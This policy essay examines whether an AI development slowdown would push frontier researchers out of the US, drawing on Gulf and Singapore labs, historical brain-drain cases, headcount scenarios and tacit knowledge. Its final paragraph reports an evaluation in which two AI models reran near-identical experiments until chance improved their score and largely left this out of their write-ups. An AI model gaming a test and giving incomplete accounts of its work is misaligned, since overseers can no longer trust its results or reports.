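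3. Congress could copy its sanctions on Cuba, which also bind foreign companies that Americans own. G42's executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, partly to keep the company's access to chips. If they did, such a law would cover G42 directly.

Conditions on chips can also restrict who may use them. In December 2024 Axios reported that a US licence for a Microsoft data centre in the UAE required the company to keep out people who worked for Chinese organisations. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that some KAUST staff feared the university's work with Chinese partners could lead to it losing access to American chips. These terms might allow a Chinese citizen straight from a Californian lab, but a Gulf employer could still prefer not to take the risk.

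The Gulf states have some bargaining power. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about US policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. Emirati funds have also invested billions of dollars in American AI. A president might exempt the UAE from a slowdown to protect that money, but researchers would have to trust that the exemption would last.

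### Why an Emirati university opened a lab in California

In May 2025 MBZUAI opened a research lab in Sunnyvale, a few miles from Google's headquarters, adding to its sites in Abu Dhabi and Paris. MBZUAI (2025) said the lab would connect it with California's researchers, startups and technology companies. The Technology Innovation Institute had also relied on engineers in Paris to help build its first Falcon models, and some of them soon left to found a startup there, Adaptive ML.

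MBZUAI could presumably have offered large salaries to anyone willing to live in Abu Dhabi, but it paid for a lab in one of the world's most expensive job markets, which suggests that too few of the people it wanted would move. It may also have wanted to be near American partners, and it doesn't publish how many of its staff work at each site. But the lab opened nine months before the war, when it was easier to persuade people that Abu Dhabi was a safe place to live.

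In a voluntary slowdown, the Sunnyvale lab could matter more than Abu Dhabi itself, because the leading labs' researchers could join it without moving. Like ByteDance's Californian office, it would be outside the labs' agreement but subject to a US law requiring a slowdown. If Congress passed such a law, the institute could offer its Californian staff a transfer to Paris. They would avoid most of the drawbacks of the Gulf and could still use chips in Abu Dhabi.

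### Singapore

Singapore's universities have risen quickly in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions by conference authors. Between 2022 and 2025 the National University of Singapore went from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. But like other universities, they are short of chips.

No Singaporean company trains models at the frontier. AI Singapore, a government programme, adapts foreign models to the languages of Southeast Asia, and has used both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Most jobs closer to frontier work are with foreign companies. Google DeepMind has a team in Singapore under Yi Tay, a Singaporean who works on Gemini, and ByteDance also employs AI researchers there. In 2025 researchers from institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua met in Singapore and produced a shared list of priorities for AI safety research.

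For a Chinese-origin researcher with a family in Palo Alto, moving to Singapore would avoid several of the problems of going back to China. The schools teach in English and offer Mandarin, so a ten-year-old could switch without falling years behind. Grandparents in Shanghai would be about five hours away. The researcher would also not have to work for a Chinese company that might take their passport.

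But Singapore has drawbacks. It doesn't allow dual nationality, and sons of permanent residents usually have to do two years of national service. Electricity is also scarce. In 2024 its data centres had a total capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, and the government planned to add at least 300 megawatts. Researchers could use chips in other countries, but most of the local employers that could rent enough of them are foreign. A law that bound US companies worldwide would stop frontier training by Google DeepMind's Singapore team, and the November 2026 export rule limits the chips that Chinese companies can use there.

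### Manus

The best-known AI company to move from China to Singapore is Butterfly Effect, which develops Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Chinese media reported that about 40 of its 120 employees in China, mainly core technical staff, moved to Singapore.

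Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, and in March they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. They later blocked the deal on national security grounds, even though Manus was by then based in Singapore and its buyer was American.

Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data at the start of June, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports. Early investors in Manus, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September, Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes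 independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

A Chinese team can move to Singapore within months, but that doesn't necessarily put it beyond Beijing's control. A Chinese engineer who moved there from OpenAI would be in a stronger position than Manus's founders, because that would not involve taking technology out of China. The engineer could still have trouble leaving China after visiting their parents, and an American company might hesitate to buy a startup they founded. Manus's case is also weak evidence about frontier training, since it built its agent largely on other companies' models.

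### Room for a few teams

The Gulf states could provide chips for more researchers than they are likely to attract. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. If each company kept a third of its chips for its own research and used 4,000 of that third for its main training run, it would have about 7,700 left for experiments. At 50 chips per researcher, as assumed for Mistral, that is enough for about 150 researchers at each company, or 300 in total, including those already there. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power roughly 63,000 more chips, though many of them will probably serve OpenAI's customers.

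Humain is also trying to attract whole companies. Its planned venture fund will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has agreed to do research and training on a large Humain site that should open by the end of 2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. Cohere's researchers can presumably use the site from Toronto, so the Gulf may contribute more to frontier work by renting chips to companies abroad than by persuading researchers to move.

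Neither the Gulf nor Singapore is likely to be a main destination. The Gulf offered large, tax-free salaries for years before the war, but they attracted professors more often than lab staff. A slowdown might persuade a well-known researcher to take 20 or 30 colleagues to Abu Dhabi in return for their own computing cluster, if Washington allowed it. Singapore would suit dozens of Chinese-origin researchers who want to live near their parents without working in China, but most employers that could give them frontier work are American or Chinese.

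## What happened when other fields were restricted or collapsed at home

Nearly all the evidence on where AI researchers go comes from years when they could still do frontier work in the United States. Scientists and programmers in some other fields have had stronger reasons to leave their home countries. The US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and in 2001 it cut off federal money for much research on human embryonic stem cells. Soviet science lost most of its funding when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove many Russian programmers abroad.

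### Stem-cell scientists after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and researchers usually obtain them by destroying an early embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines, but anyone who also held federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory.

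The best-known departure came before President Bush's August 2001 announcement limiting federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, had to suspend privately funded work on campus that April, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK*, and then left for Britain, citing political uncertainty. US labs could also lose researchers while Congress was still debating an AI slowdown.

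*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) tested whether others were likely to follow. In autumn 2005 Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists at American universities and institutes, and a few months later asked similar questions of biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem-cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of the other researchers. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more likely to expect to move.

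The stem-cell group was also 1.6 times as likely to have had a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad (California Stem Cell Report, *Hard Data*, 2006). But Levine warned that there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions (BioEdge, *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*). About a third of all offers came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. Levine said that California had helped to prevent moves abroad and that most scientists would rather stay in the country (Capitol Weekly, *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*).

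Stem-cell researchers' later moves fit that remark. Affiliations on published papers show a small rise in moves abroad around 2003, but the rise was not clearly larger than among other life scientists and soon reversed. Of the human embryonic stem-cell researchers outside California who moved to another city, about 5 per cent chose California in 2003 and 12 per cent in 2006.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured research output rather than tracking researchers. They counted later papers that cited 16 early studies of human embryonic stem cells, and compared American and foreign output. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they used RNA interference, another American breakthrough of 1998, as a comparison that the policy didn't affect. US stem-cell output was 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from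 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Furman and colleagues think the elite universities could raise private money more easily. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but then matched the expected level, while papers by Americans alone did worse.

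*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect. The United States produced 34 per cent of the field's papers from 1999 to 2010, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. The paper also reports an early lag, which a total for the whole period can hide, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the paper's data, the work became concentrated in states that funded it, and Americans co-wrote more papers with researchers in countries with permissive rules.

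*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that China appealed to American biomedical researchers in many fields, but mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Singapore appealed more specifically to stem-cell scientists.

The 2001 stem-cell policy most resembles a slowdown at a single AI lab, because willing employers remained in the same country. A law that covered every American lab would leave no equivalent of California. Stem-cell work was also cheap enough for a rich donor to equip a laboratory, which isn't true of frontier training. Private companies already pay for most frontier AI, so a law that stopped them from training models would remove the kind of private funding that helped stem-cell research recover.

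### Encryption software in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could sell strong encryption freely in the US, but until the end of 1996 the mass-market software they exported could generally use keys of no more than 40 bits. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations.

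American companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and some found foreigners to write it:

- **RSA Data Security**, a Californian company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had already written a widely used free encryption library.
- **Sun Microsystems** announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it owned a stake. The Commerce Department then looked into whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help.
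- **Network Associates** owned PGP, a program for encrypting email. The rules covered software but not printed books, so volunteers in Europe could scan PGP's published source code and rebuild the program. In 1998 the company's Dutch subsidiary began selling a version that a Swiss firm had built from the printed code.

Open-source projects went further in keeping cryptographic work outside the United States. Theo de Raadt ran OpenBSD, a free operating system, from Calgary, and developers outside the United States wrote its cryptographic code. Niels Provos, a German student in Michigan, drove to Canada to work on that code. FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic, accepted no code from Americans, although John Gilmore, an American, funded the project.

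A few people made larger changes. Vince Cate, an American programmer who had moved to the Caribbean island of Anguilla, gave up his US citizenship in 1998 because American rules also restricted the help citizens could give foreign encryption projects. Some AI researchers could face the same choice under a law that applied to US persons.

Nobody seems to have counted the programmers who emigrated because of US export rules on encryption. The closest available measure is the number of encryption products made outside the United States, which researchers at George Washington University found grew from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997 to 805 in 35 countries in June 1999. The figures don't show how much of that growth came from the export rules, since demand was rising everywhere as people began to shop online. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

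Encryption resembles frontier AI in that private companies did much of the work and the US government considered it important to national security. But Americans could lawfully write strong encryption at home and were restricted only in exporting it, whereas an AI slowdown would restrict the work itself. Encryption was also easier to build abroad, since a foreign programmer could make a good product with a textbook and an ordinary computer. A foreign AI team would need a large cluster and know-how that the leading labs don't publish, so American companies would find it much harder to buy the same work abroad.

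### Soviet scientists after 1991

Soviet scientists lost far more than one source of funding. Russia's spending on research fell from about 2 per cent of national income in 1990 to about 0.7 per cent in 1992, while national income was shrinking. Inflation destroyed the value of salaries. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes a near-collapse of the state's research infrastructure while many specialists were leaving.

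Leaving had also become much easier. The Soviet government had tightly restricted emigration, so some of the people who left in the early 1990s had probably wanted to go for years. The number of departures therefore doesn't measure how many people would have left because of lost pay alone. Most foreign researchers in California can already leave whenever they like, so a slowdown wouldn't release a similar backlog.

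*Conceptualising Re-Migration* (Karaulova, 2014) cites an estimate that as many as 10,000 scientists emigrated in 1993. Germany, Israel, the United States and Greece were among the main destinations, and very few people returned. Russia alone had about 645,000 researchers that year, so the emigrants were at most about 1.6 per cent of the total. Leaving science was far more common. The number of researchers in Russia fell by more than 470,000 between 1990 and 1995. Even if 10,000 had emigrated in each of those five years, emigration would account for only about a tenth of the fall. Some of the rest retired, and many took other work in Russia.

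Mathematicians left at a higher rate. More than 1,000 emigrated, nearly a tenth of all Soviet mathematicians, and about 30 per cent of those who left settled in the United States, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Mathematicians need little equipment and can show their ability in published proofs, which probably made them easier for foreign universities to hire.

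In many fields, the scientists who emigrated differed from those who stayed. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli examined more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in top Soviet journals just before the Soviet Union broke up. Those who emigrated were younger, more often men, and more productive. Russia also lost some of its most prominent mathematicians. According to *The Exodus Equation* (Blua, 2016), more than 30 of the speakers invited to the 1986 world congress of mathematicians came from the Soviet Union, but only five at the 2010 congress worked at Russian universities. This comparison slightly exaggerates Russia's loss because the 1986 figure includes the other Soviet republics.

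After the Soviet Union collapsed, a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 28,000 Soviet scientists about $500 each, then worth many months' pay. Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cut-off for a grant and found that receiving one made them more likely to stay in science.

Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, found that American researchers cited Soviet-era papers more often after their authors moved to the United States, and concluded that immigrant scientists can be an important channel for spreading knowledge. Soviet science had developed largely apart from Western science, so much of it was unfamiliar to Americans, and emigrants could explain it in person. Frontier labs keep much of their knowledge secret, so a departing researcher could similarly spread knowledge that outsiders lack.

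But new ideas didn't lead to much more mathematics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. Some moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. The Soviet mathematicians who arrived made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total. This is probably because university posts and journal pages were limited.

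A foreign AI lab with a fixed number of chips could have the same problem. The lab could still advance faster if the newcomers knew which experiments were worth running, and this knowledge would help a lab that was a year behind more than one that had nearly caught up.

### Russian software developers in 2022

The Russian case is the best measured of the four. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracks 15,543 highly active developers using the locations they list on their public GitHub profiles. All of them were in Russia in February 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Wachs checked their profiles again in June and November 2022.

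| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Ten comparison countries in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| No valid location | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The share of developers listing a new country was 7.4 per cent in June and had risen further by November, after Russia began to call up reservists. Wachs estimates that between 11 and 30 per cent of active Russian and Belarusian developers had left, depending on how many of those who hid their location or deleted their profile had also gone. The true figure could be a little below 11 per cent, because some people in Moscow may have listed a foreign city to reassure clients. Some of the moves also came before the invasion.

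Developers who left had been more active than those who stayed. They were 11.1 per cent of the group but had made 14.0 per cent of its code contributions in 2019 and 2020. They also had more collaborators, and 43 per cent had worked with people in other countries, compared with 24 per cent of those who stayed. They were far more likely than chance to move to a country where they already had a collaborator. A frontier researcher whose former colleagues work at a lab in Paris or Beijing may therefore be more likely to leave than one who knows nobody there.

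Their destinations varied widely. The United States took the most, at 12 per cent, followed by Germany and Georgia, and China was not among the top 20. Many went to places that Russians could enter quickly, including Georgia, Armenia and Turkey. The arrivals nearly doubled the number of active GitHub developers in Georgia. Georgian companies did not necessarily have jobs for them, but many could keep working remotely for a foreign client or employer.

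Specialists in large training runs would have fewer employers to choose from than the Russians who emigrated, but less reason to hurry. Russian men feared conscription, sanctions threatened their employers, and some people left because they opposed the war. A researcher at a lab that had slowed down could spend months comparing offers. Chinese scientists who left the United States after 2018 also had fears, so they are a poor guide to how people respond to less interesting work.

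### How many left, who went first and where the work went

More people left when they had more to lose by staying, though the four cases can only be ranked roughly because the measurements differ so much.

| Case | What staying would have meant | Share who left the country |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Limits on exports, but not on work at home | No count; a few known cases |
| Stem cells, from 2001 | Less federal money for some research | No clear rise |
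| Soviet mathematicians, after 1991 | Very low pay and failing institutions | Nearly 10% over several years |
| Russian developers, 2021–22 | War, sanctions and the risk of conscription | At least 11% listed a new country within 21 months |

Even after the two most severe shocks, most people stayed. None of the four cases matches a long AI slowdown, in which researchers could keep their salaries but might have to stop doing the work they moved to California for. They would lose more than stem-cell scientists did, but much less than Soviet scientists did. If the ranking holds, the outcome would be between no clear rise in departures and about a tenth of researchers leaving.

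The figure could be higher for frontier AI researchers because many of them come from other countries. An Indian or French researcher in San Francisco could leave the US by going home, whereas Soviet scientists, Russian developers and most of the American stem-cell scientists who considered moving abroad faced leaving their home country.

The Soviet and Russian emigrants were more productive than average. Many of the strongest stem-cell researchers could continue their work at home because their universities could raise private money. Highly skilled people may therefore be the first to find a way around a restriction, whether by emigrating or by other means. There is no comparable evidence about who left over encryption.

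When the US government restricted stem-cell research and encryption software, work moved abroad more than people did. American stem-cell scientists stayed and wrote papers with colleagues in Britain or Israel, and American software companies paid Australians and Swiss to write code. Soviet and Russian emigrants, by contrast, mostly took their work with them. A slowdown would also restrict an activity, so a count of departing researchers could miss much of the work that moved abroad. A US lab might pay a foreign company to train a model, or investors might move their money from San Francisco to a team already in Paris. Either would require enough chips in places where the slowdown didn't legally apply, which neither stem-cell scientists nor encryption programmers had needed.

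## How many might move and what they would carry with them

If a tenth of frontier researchers left the country, as in the worst historical cases, that would be a few hundred people. A better estimate would need the number of frontier researchers at the leading US labs, which they don't publish.

### Counting the researchers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in all roles on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,000 in 2025 and has hired quickly since, so 7,000 is a reasonable guess for late 2026. Google DeepMind probably has around 6,000. The three labs together would have about 18,300 employees.

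Perhaps a quarter of the labs' staff work outside the United States, mostly for DeepMind. OpenAI's British company averaged only 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The labs therefore have roughly 14,000 staff in the US. If two in five are researchers or engineers, and half of those work on training rather than on products or security, there are about 2,800 frontier researchers. If the labs have 12,000 to 16,000 US staff and 10 to 30 per cent of them are frontier researchers, the number could be from 1,200 to 4,800.

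One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* guessed that fewer than a few thousand people worldwide had ever used large clusters for AI experiments. The labs have grown several times over since then.

### Three scenarios

The number of extra people who go to destination $j$ is

$$M_j = N \times s \times q \times d_j$$

$N$ is the number of frontier researchers in the US, and $s$ is the share whose work the slowdown stops. $q$ is the share of those people who leave their lab because of the slowdown, not counting ordinary turnover, and $d_j$ is the share of leavers who choose destination $j$.

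The first scenario is a six-week delay at all three labs. In the second, the three labs agree to halt frontier training for a year, including at their overseas offices, while Meta, xAI and startups carry on. The third is a three-year federal ban that covers all work on US soil and by US companies anywhere. All the inputs are judgements, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| Input | Six-week delay | One-year halt | Three-year ban |
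|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers in the US ($N$) | 2,800 (1,200–4,800) | 2,800 (1,200–4,800) | 2,800 (1,200–4,800) |
| Share whose work stops ($s$) | 30% (10–50%) | 60% (40–80%) | 80% (60–100%) |
| Share of those who leave because of it ($q$) | 0.5% (0–2%) | 15% (5–30%) | 30% (10–60%) |
| Share of leavers who go abroad | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 40% (20–60%) |

The values of $s$ reflect how much research could continue. Anthropic's delay stopped one large pretraining run but not its smaller experiments, whereas a three-year ban would probably cover most work on stronger models.

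For the delay, $q$ is close to zero because nobody has reported an exodus after the pauses of 2026. The 15 per cent for a year-long halt is based on the survey of stem-cell scientists. The share who expected to leave their institution was 13 percentage points higher among them than among other biomedical researchers. They were looking three to four years ahead, and people move less often than they expect to, which both suggest a lower figure for one year. But a full halt would also take away more of the work, which suggests a higher one. The 30 per cent for the ban is simply double the figure for the halt, and has the weakest basis of any number here.

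Most researchers who left their labs during a voluntary halt would stay in the United States because other American employers would still be training models. The ban would remove that option, so the share going abroad doubles. These inputs imply that just under a tenth of all frontier researchers would emigrate, close to the proportion of Soviet mathematicians who did. That is a high rate for people who could keep their salaries, though many of them would be returning to their home countries.

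In this illustration, which is not a forecast, a six-week delay would cause about four people to leave their labs, and perhaps one of them would go abroad.

| Where leavers go (illustration) | One-year halt | Three-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| US companies still training frontier models | 151 | 0 |
| Safety work, other US jobs or retirement | 50 | 403 |
| China | 20 | 101 |
| Europe and Britain | 20 | 101 |
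| Other countries | 10 | 67 |
| **Total leaving their lab** | **252** | **672** |
| **Total going abroad** | **50** | **269** |

Employers could hire this many people. A dozen Chinese companies might hire 360 people from US labs in a single year, and European-owned labs may have room for about 250 by the end of 2027. The 101 people going to China would be in addition to ordinary returns. If 15 to 50 per cent of the 2,800 have ties to China and 2 per cent of those return each year, 25 to 84 would return over three years anyway.

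The next table changes one input at a time for the three-year ban and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | People going abroad at its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers in the US | 115 | 461 |
| Share whose work stops | 202 | 336 |
| Share of those who leave because of it | 90 | 538 |
| Share of leavers who go abroad | 134 | 403 |

The estimate ranges from 14 people going abroad, if every input is at its lowest value, to about 1,700, if every input is at its highest. At the high end, European labs would run out of places. The estimate depends most on how willing people are to leave, which is also the hardest input to measure in advance, so a confidential survey of lab staff would improve it more than an exact headcount would.

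The law could also affect how many researchers move. Another commenter on the same post expected governments to nationalise the labs and forbid AI researchers to emigrate. Such a ban would bring the number close to zero if it worked, but the United States would find it very hard to stop a French citizen from going home.

A head count also gives every researcher equal weight. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China, two founded companies, two took leadership posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Emigrants also tend to be more productive than average. If the gap were as large as among Russian developers, 269 emigrants would account for as much output as about 340 average researchers.

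### Tacit knowledge and secrets

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had already built the laser, and even those people didn't always know which details mattered.

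Similarly, an AI researcher who has seen dozens of strange training curves may not be able to state a rule for which ones are harmless, but can sit beside a new colleague and point out the harmless ones.

Other valuable knowledge is easy to write down, but labs keep it secret. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators had spent only eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If outsiders could learn that much in eleven weeks, an engineer who has worked there for three years could probably pass on useful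 facts in an afternoon, though trade-secret law forbids it.

Rivals can also learn from a lab without hiring anyone. Anthropic told investors that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some experts think much of this was distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times and training another model on the answers. Rivals can copy a model's behaviour this way, but they don't learn how to train its successor.

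Both kinds of knowledge lose value as methods change. Suppose half of what a researcher knows about current methods is out of date after a year. If methods change twice as fast, half is out of date after six months and three-quarters after a year. A slowdown would make the knowledge last longer. If American methods stopped changing, what a departing researcher knew would stay valuable until foreign labs had worked it out for themselves.

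A long halt could also erode know-how at home. American weapons plants stopped making a classified material called Fogbank in 1989. When they tried again in the 2000s, it took them years to succeed, partly because nobody had known that an impurity in the old process was essential. A lab that did no large training runs for three years might have similar trouble restarting, even if every researcher had stayed.

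Some know-how belongs to a whole team. One person knows how to prepare the data, another knows how to keep 50,000 chips working in sync, and each knows whose judgement to trust on what. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied more than 1,000 star analysts on Wall Street. Analysts who changed firms alone tended to do worse for years afterwards, while those who moved with teammates did much better. Analysts depend far less on special equipment than AI researchers do, but the result suggests that ten people from one pretraining team would be more useful to a lab in Beijing than ten strangers from three American companies.

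### What Meta's hires produced

Meta's recruiting in 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment in acquiring frontier know-how by hiring researchers. The company had plenty of chips, but its Llama 4 models, released that April, had disappointed developers. By the end of the summer it had hired several dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Meta announced the lab. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 52, compared with 18 for the stronger of the two Llama 4 models it had tested and 57 for the leading models at the time. Meta said it could now match the stronger Llama 4 model's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. So the hires probably helped Meta nearly catch up within a year.

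The recruits did not put their new lab in the lead. In November 2026, the top two models on the research group Epoch AI's capability index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). At least two of the recruits had little time to contribute because they returned to OpenAI within about a month.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newcomers. Meta already employed many capable researchers, spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and could study its competitors' published work. Llama 4 may also have been an unusually poor starting point. The episode is reasonable evidence that a company with money, staff and chips can close most of a gap quickly by hiring. It does not show that a foreign lab with the people but not the chips could do the same.

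### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The chip industry has a longer record of such moves. Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in 2009, took a teaching post at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, alleging that he had passed its trade secrets to Samsung.

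Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, a few months ahead of TSMC's equivalent, and won part of Apple's order for that year's iPhone processor. That August, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year, but by then the ruling could do little to protect TSMC's lead.

In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was making 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he apparently never acted on, Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had done in three years what normally takes at least ten. In 2022 independent analysts found 7-nanometre SMIC chips in a product that had been on sale since about 2021, three years after TSMC began making such chips in volume.

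Liang clearly mattered, but he didn't do this alone. Samsung had large research teams, its own factories and several other former TSMC engineers. SMIC had government money and thousands of staff. It could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, because the Dutch government would not license their export. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without them, but at higher cost, and further progress was slow.

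People also remember Liang because his moves paid off. Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC and had at least as much experience as Liang, became head of a new chip company in Wuhan in 2019. But the company had no working factory where he could use that experience. It ran out of money and never made chips in volume.

### What extra people add without extra chips

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combines the two in a simple equation, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

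$$P \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$P$ is the speed of software progress, meaning how quickly a lab gets better at using its hardware. $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments.

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has 200 researchers and hires 100 equally skilled people from California, but can't get any more chips. Its labour rises by 50 per cent, but its progress speeds up by only about 25 per cent ($1.5^{0.55} \approx 1.25$), because each researcher now has a third less computing power. If the lab had also bought 50 per cent more chips, its progress would have sped up by 50 per cent.

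This estimate treats the newcomers only as extra staff. If they also know which experiments will fail, and the lab can therefore skip a third of its tests, the same chips can run 50 per cent more useful tests. The gain then rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Know-how can partly substitute for extra chips, which is why a lab short of chips might pay the most for it.

The exponents are uncertain, but they can be estimated from spending, because in this kind of equation a company that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so personnel made up about 26 per cent of the total. With an exponent of 0.26 for labour, the 100 newcomers would speed up progress by only 11 per cent. But those costs include salespeople and the chips that serve customers,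 so they are weak evidence about research alone. The equation also fails at the extremes, because a lab below some minimum number of chips can't do a frontier training run, however many people it hires.

Researchers who moved would lose access to most of the computing power they were used to. At a lab with a tenth as much computing power per person, a researcher would contribute about 35 per cent of what they did before, according to the original equation, leaving aside any special know-how.

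Anthropic couldn't easily get out of most of its computing contracts in a slowdown. Fried puts its commitments at $637 billion, while another estimate is $800 billion, and many of the contracts require minimum payments even if the capacity goes unused. Anthropic would therefore have spare computing capacity for safety research, which might persuade some people to stay. Its contract with SpaceX, under which it expects to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, is easier to end because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then rent the chips to a startup staffed by former Anthropic employees, if the slowdown didn't cover startups.

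### AI systems that do research

In the production function, labour can come from AI systems as well as people. If AI could do all of it, a lab would need only chips and a good enough model, so it would hardly matter where researchers moved.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

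Tadepalli argues that AI's direct share of the speed-up is less than half. A company whose researchers test ideas faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. If this is right, a researcher who left for a lab with good AI tools but few chips would keep less of the speed-up than METR's figure implies.

METR published a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it, and by this measure some abilities were still improving exponentially. But the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests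 for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a new training technique, giving each 3,000 chip-hours (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement human researchers had recently achieved with a method the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

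OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, or 35 per cent on a more generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, with little or no mention of this in their write-ups.

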